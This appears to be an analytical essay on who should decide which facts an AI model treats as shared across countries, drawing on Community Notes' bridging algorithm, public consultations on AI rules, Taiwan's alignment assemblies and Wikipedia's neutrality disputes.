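A national version of a model differs from a persona because it may involve new training as well as new instructions. A direct test would ask the national version and the original model the same checkable questions, including some on subjects where local opinion or the local government is mistaken. The test would have to be large, because a tester needs about 300 answers in a row without a false one to be 95% confident that a model answers a given question falsely less than 1% of the time. Testing 1,000 questions this way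 in 190 countries would take 57 million answers. A company can generate that many cheaply, but someone still has to supply a trustworthy answer key.

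## Who should decide what counts as a shared fact?

Any test of a model's accuracy needs an answer key, so someone must decide which questions have the same answer everywhere and what those answers are. Either decision can go wrong. After a dam bursts and floods a town, a government might call the death toll a matter of "national perspective" even though it is a fact. An AI company might mark one verdict on whether officials were to blame as correct, although blame is partly a moral judgement.

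### Five candidates

| Who decides | Expertise | Legitimacy | Resistance to capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Strong on models, weak on most places and subjects | Weak, since users can't vote them out | Weak against governments and large customers |
| Governments | Strong on their own laws and records | Strong on law in a democracy, weak on disputes about their own conduct | Weak, since they are often a party to the dispute |
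| Expert bodies | Strongest within their own subject | Depends on how openly they work | Depends on who appoints and pays them |
| Affected communities | Strong on local events and customs | Strong on their own norms | Weak where leaders or a majority can silence dissenters |
| Agreement across opposed groups | Limited to what the participants know | Strong if the main groups take part | Strong against any one group, weak against errors they share |

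Developers can't entirely avoid deciding what counts as a shared fact, because they have to apply whatever standard anyone chooses. But technology companies have a mixed record of judging facts. In February 2021 Facebook treated an open question as settled when it began removing posts claiming that Covid-19 was man-made. It dropped the ban in May, when scientists and the US government were taking the possibility of a laboratory leak more seriously.

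The public doesn't much trust these companies either. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, surveyed more than 6,000 people in 70 countries during 2025. Its *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 55% trusted AI chatbots but only about 34% trusted the companies that make them. Of the people and institutions the survey asked about, only family doctors and public research institutions were trusted more than chatbots. This somewhat supports giving experts a larger role, although people can trust a source that is wrong.

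Expert bodies make mistakes too. In March 2020 the World Health Organization stated as fact that Covid-19 was not airborne, and later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. A government can also capture an expert body. From 2007 Argentina's government interfered with the national statistics institute, which then reported inflation far below independent estimates. In 2011 the government fined economists who published higher figures. Official standards of truth carry the same risk on a larger scale. People also differ in how acceptable they would find a government's involvement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that people in Southeast Asia have more trust in their own governments to regulate AI than people elsewhere do, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

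Affected communities often know things that governments and scientists never learn, and the argument from self-government gives them a strong claim to set their own norms. But a village that survived a massacre and the village whose militia carried it out are both local communities, and someone has to choose which to ask. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) argue in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* that choosing whose views to include, and how much weight to give them, is a policy decision that statistics can't settle. They would let designers give extra weight to expertise or to fairness. Expertise seems the better reason for extra weight in establishing how many people died, and fairness in deciding how to commemorate them.

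No candidate does well on all three measures, so dividing the work makes sense. Expert bodies could write the answer key and publish their evidence, while affected people could challenge it with testimony and documents. Governments would supply their laws and records but would not certify the result. If a challenge raised serious doubt, developers would have their models describe the question as open and report who holds which view. This arrangement still needs a way to tell serious challenges from merely loud ones, and a procedure for finding agreement between opponents might help.

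### How Community Notes looks for agreement

The largest working example is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter). Since January 2021, volunteers have written short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers have rated how helpful the notes are. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar systems.

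*Understanding Birdwatch*, which uses the system's original name, explains the equation at its centre. For a rater *u* and a note *n*, the predicted rating is

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The constant *μ* reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and *i_u* reflects how generous this rater is. The numbers *f_u* and *f_n* represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. The remaining term, *i_n*, is the note's score, which contains only the approval that generous raters and shared viewpoints don't explain.

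X doesn't ask volunteers about their politics. A program finds the values for all these numbers together that best fit the ratings, so people who tend to like the same notes end up with similar viewpoints. The program also penalizes large values, and in the published design the penalty is five times heavier on the rater and note terms (0.15) than on the viewpoints (0.03). So when a shared viewpoint and a good note would explain the same ratings equally well, the program attributes them mostly to the viewpoint.

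A small example shows how this differs from a vote. Suppose 800 raters belong to a blue camp with viewpoint −1 and 200 belong to a green camp with viewpoint +1. All of them are equally generous (*i_u* = 0), and the constant is 0.2. Note A attacks a green politician. It gets a "helpful" rating from 90% of the blue camp and 10% of the green camp, so its two terms have to satisfy

$$0.9 = 0.2 + i_n - f_n \qquad\qquad 0.1 = 0.2 + i_n + f_n$$

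Adding the equations gives *i_n* = 0.3, and subtracting them gives *f_n* = −0.4. Note B corrects a date, and 70% of each camp rates it helpful.

| Note | Blue camp | Green camp | All raters | Viewpoint *f_n* | Score *i_n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 74% | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |

Note A would win a simple vote by 74% to 70%, but under X's published rule a note needs a score of about 0.4 to appear, so only Note B does. The example leaves out the penalties, which would lower both scores somewhat. If the blue camp recruited another 10,000 raters who voted the same way, Note A's score would still be 0.3, because it depends on the average rating in each camp, not the number of raters. This makes it hard for one large group to take over the system. However, a group could rate like its opponents for months, until the system classed it with them, and then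 support its own notes.

### How well the notes work

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that X showed 9.0% of the notes that people wrote in a period of about three months ending in May 2026. Disagreement among raters is only one reason the rest didn't appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54% of notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, in practice the minimum a note needs to appear. A note may therefore be missing because too few people rated it, so readers can't take its absence as a sign that a post is accurate or that the facts are in dispute.

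Notes that do appear seem to be accurate, at least on Covid-19 vaccines, the subject researchers have checked most carefully. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and others, which judged 97% of a sample of vaccine notes entirely accurate. Claims about vaccines can be checked against large trials and official records, so the figure might be lower for notes about a war in which both armies lie. Miller and colleagues also cite research in which reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% once it had a note.

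Slow notes are a weakness because posts spread fastest when they are new. X sends AI note writers several lists of posts that users have questioned. In June 2026, half of the posts on the broadest list were more than three hours old when they were added, and half of those on the narrowest were at least about ten hours old. The writers then had to draft a note and wait for people to rate it.

### What happens when AI writes the notes

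X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025, although people still decide which ones appear. By September 2026, the number of notes shown each day had risen by 86%. Other changes on X may have contributed to the rise, but AI writers clearly supply much of the total. In June 2026, a single system, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes X showed while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings. On posts where someone else also proposed a note, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time.

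People still write notes on posts that AI writers don't cover. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had notes proposed only by AI and 30% had notes proposed only by people. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X, think volunteers saw the AI's note on the first group of posts and found it good enough that they didn't write their own. Some of those posts might not have received a human note even without the AI's.

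The Community Writer is efficient partly because its developers trained it to predict which notes raters will approve. It drops drafts that will probably fail, and it can delete a note after as few as three ratings if the early signs are bad. This saves volunteers' time, but a true correction that most raters would dislike may never reach them, or may be deleted before ten people have seen it. X's owner also built the system that writes most of the notes X shows. The company has published the code and holds the system to the same rules as outside AI writers, so outsiders can at least check it for bias.

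In February 2026 X added collaborative notes, which an AI drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' suggestions. De and colleagues examined 19,146 versions of these notes. The AI adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2% of those that expressed a personal value judgement. Revision made the notes more helpful on average, though suggestions from people with extreme viewpoints brought smaller improvements. Communities might challenge an answer key in much the same way, with evidence counting for more than personal values. So far, however, only 1.8% of collaborative notes have appeared publicly, and the typical one attracted five raters, compared with 23 for a note written by a person.

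### Both camps can be wrong

Agreement between opponents is evidence that a claim is true, because each side would normally be glad to catch the other in a mistake. The evidence is weaker when both sides rely on the same sources. Suppose each camp approves 70% of true notes and 20% of false ones. One camp's approval then multiplies the odds that a note is true by 3.5. If the camps judge independently, approval from both multiplies the odds by 3.5 × 3.5, or about 12. If both get their news from the same state broadcaster and always make the same mistakes, approval from both multiplies the odds by only 3.5.

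National myths are the worst case for this method. Suppose 80% of each camp, blue and green, believes that their country's army killed no civilians in a border war. With the same constant as before, a note repeating the myth scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and appears. A note citing photographs of the graves gets approval from the other 20% of each camp, scores 0 and stays hidden. The camps are divided over taxes and abortion rather than the war, and the people who would contest this claim live across the border.

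The method can also suppress a true note that only one side accepts. If 90% of the blue camp and 20% of the green camp approve of a correction, it scores 0.35 and just misses the threshold. Community Notes is better at finding corrections that people are ready to accept than at deciding what is true. A developer could use cross-camp approval to choose the clearest wording for a settled fact, or to notice that a fact they thought was settled is in dispute. But a low score isn't a good reason to remove a well-supported fact from the answer key.

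The same idea may work better for questions about values. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues, including abortion and gun control. For each question *x*, let *s₁* and *s₂* be the approval an answer *y* gets from each side. They first rule out any answer that could gain approval from one side without losing it from the other. From the remaining set *P*, they pick the answer with the smallest gap:

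$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in P(x)} \left| s_1(x,y) - s_2(x,y) \right|$$

Every issue had an answer that both sides rated highly. The reply that won most often was short, with one paragraph for each side. Approval of these replies differed between the sides by less than 5 percentage points on average, and was less than 10 points lower than people's approval of replies that took their own side. Stray and colleagues deliberately left out factual disputes. For example, they asked whether people favoured carbon taxes, but not whether the climate is changing. An answer that gave equal space to both views of the climate might also win approval from both sides, but it would mislead readers.

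### Asking the public to write the rules

AI companies have tried letting the public influence their models' rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They used Polis, an online tool that groups people by how they vote and picks out statements that different groups support. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution matched Anthropic's own, and the public version emphasized objectivity more. An experimental model that Anthropic trained on the public version showed less social bias than a comparison model and was about as capable. Anthropic carried only one of the public principles over to its later commercial models, on respect for people with disabilities.

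OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a broader exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of whom lived in the United States. Without reading the company's rules, participants ranked four possible answers to each of several sensitive questions and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to those rules, called the Model Spec, and participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and objectivity, and most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

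The disagreement over pseudoscience suggests that consultation may not settle a factual standard. People can support objectivity in general and still dislike what it requires when a chatbot discusses a belief they hold. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that participants' answers suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. Participants had to be able to read English, and OpenAI didn't check the final wording with them. The company used the exercise to learn about public opinion but kept the final decision for itself.

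The same participants also wrote and rated criteria for good answers. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of 986 questions and about 15,000 of these criteria. One question asks about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. Participants wanted verifiable facts and a respectful tone. But some wanted no moral or religious commentary, others wanted the Islamic background, and others wanted the model to mention the disadvantages for women. The whole debate is similar, in that people agree that the facts should be right but disagree about which ones belong in the answer.

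For each question, Hitzig and colleagues also made a short list of up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. They acknowledge that this list often reflects the dominant views among participants. For Senegal, the list kept the effect on gender equality and dropped the Islamic background. A third of the participants were American, though only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so a different group might well have chosen differently.

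Taiwan has used public assemblies to influence policy as well as company rules. In a transcript published by PDIS, a digital innovation office in Taiwan's government, a speaker describes "Alignment Assemblies" as a way for communities to respond when AI disregards their knowledge or norms. The speaker compares them to an earlier Taiwanese consultation about Uber, and says the aim is a rough consensus on how AI should behave. In March 2024, about 450 citizens, recruited through text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, met online to discuss how platforms should deal with fraud and AI-generated deception. That July, Taiwan passed an anti-fraud law that requires advertising platforms to verify advertisers' identities. An assembly recruited at random has a better claim to speak for the public than one made up of volunteers. But this assembly decided what platforms should have to do about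 false content, and left open who would determine what was false.

### What people say they want

No large cross-national survey seems to have asked people directly whether AI should give the same answers everywhere or adapt them to each place. The closest evidence suggests most people would find the question too simple.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed instructions that 1,500 people from 75 countries had written for an imaginary AI. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and no other value came up in even a quarter. The instructions were only a few sentences long, so people who left truthfulness out may have taken it for granted. But those who mentioned it meant different things. Some wanted sourced claims, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the AI to include unpopular views. An answer key written by a scientific academy would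 satisfy those who wanted expert opinion and might annoy those who wanted unpopular views. The participants were all English-speaking online workers, and the study's coders agreed only moderately about which values a response expressed.

People also disagree about what "local" means. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries, asking which three parts of their identity mattered most to their culture. Religion or tradition came first (48%), followed by family (39%) and nationality (36%). In Nigeria, 70% chose ethnicity or tribe and 27% chose nationality. A Nigerian edition of a chatbot would therefore be local in a sense that many Nigerians don't consider very important. It would also give the national government a natural claim to speak for people who might prefer someone else to represent them.

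### Wikipedia's longer test

Wikipedia's volunteers have been deciding what to present as fact since 2001. Under their neutrality rule, they must represent significant views fairly, each in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources. The rule excludes a view's popularity among editors or the general public. An article about a vaccine should therefore follow the medical literature, even if a third of a country thinks the vaccine is dangerous. This avoids the weakness in definitions of pluralism that count a claim as reasonable because many people believe it.

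The rule shifts the argument to which sources are reliable. Editors of the English edition discuss sources in public and keep a list of their conclusions. In 2017, for example, they decided that the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, was generally unreliable. Anyone can read the discussion and reopen it, but users can't do that with an AI company's training data. The rule also excludes knowledge that nobody has published. The island fishers who know where a fish spawns couldn't add the place to Wikipedia until a researcher or journalist published it.

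Wikipedia also shows what happens when separate communities apply similar rules. Each language has its own edition, with its own editors and administrators. In 2010 Brent Hecht and Darren Gergle compared 25 editions and found that 74% of the subjects they covered appeared in only one language. Many of these differences are harmless. Finnish editors, for example, naturally write about more Finnish villages. But editions can also frame the same event differently. The Japanese article on the mass killing of Chinese civilians and prisoners in Nanjing in 1937 has a title that means "Nanjing Incident", while the Chinese title means "Nanjing Massacre".

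Croatian Wikipedia shows how local control can fail. A 2021 report commissioned and published by the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, found that a group of nationalist administrators had dominated the edition from about 2011 to 2020. They blocked editors who objected and let articles play down the crimes of Croatia's fascist government during the Second World War. For years the edition described Jasenovac, where that government murdered tens of thousands of Serbs, Jews and Roma, as a collection and labour camp. The edition had the same neutrality rule as the others, but the administrators had driven out the editors who might have enforced it against them.

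Most speakers of Croatian can read Serbian, and vice versa, but many of the people most likely to challenge Croatian Wikipedia's article on Jasenovac were writing in a separate Serbian edition, which had its own biases. Editors from other parts of Wikipedia eventually helped remove the group's leading administrator, and Croatian editors began correcting the articles. An AI company that appointed a panel in each country to approve local facts would risk the same problem. For a question like Jasenovac, the panel would need Serbian, Jewish and Roma historians as well as Croatian ones, and people outside Croatia would need a way to appeal its decision.
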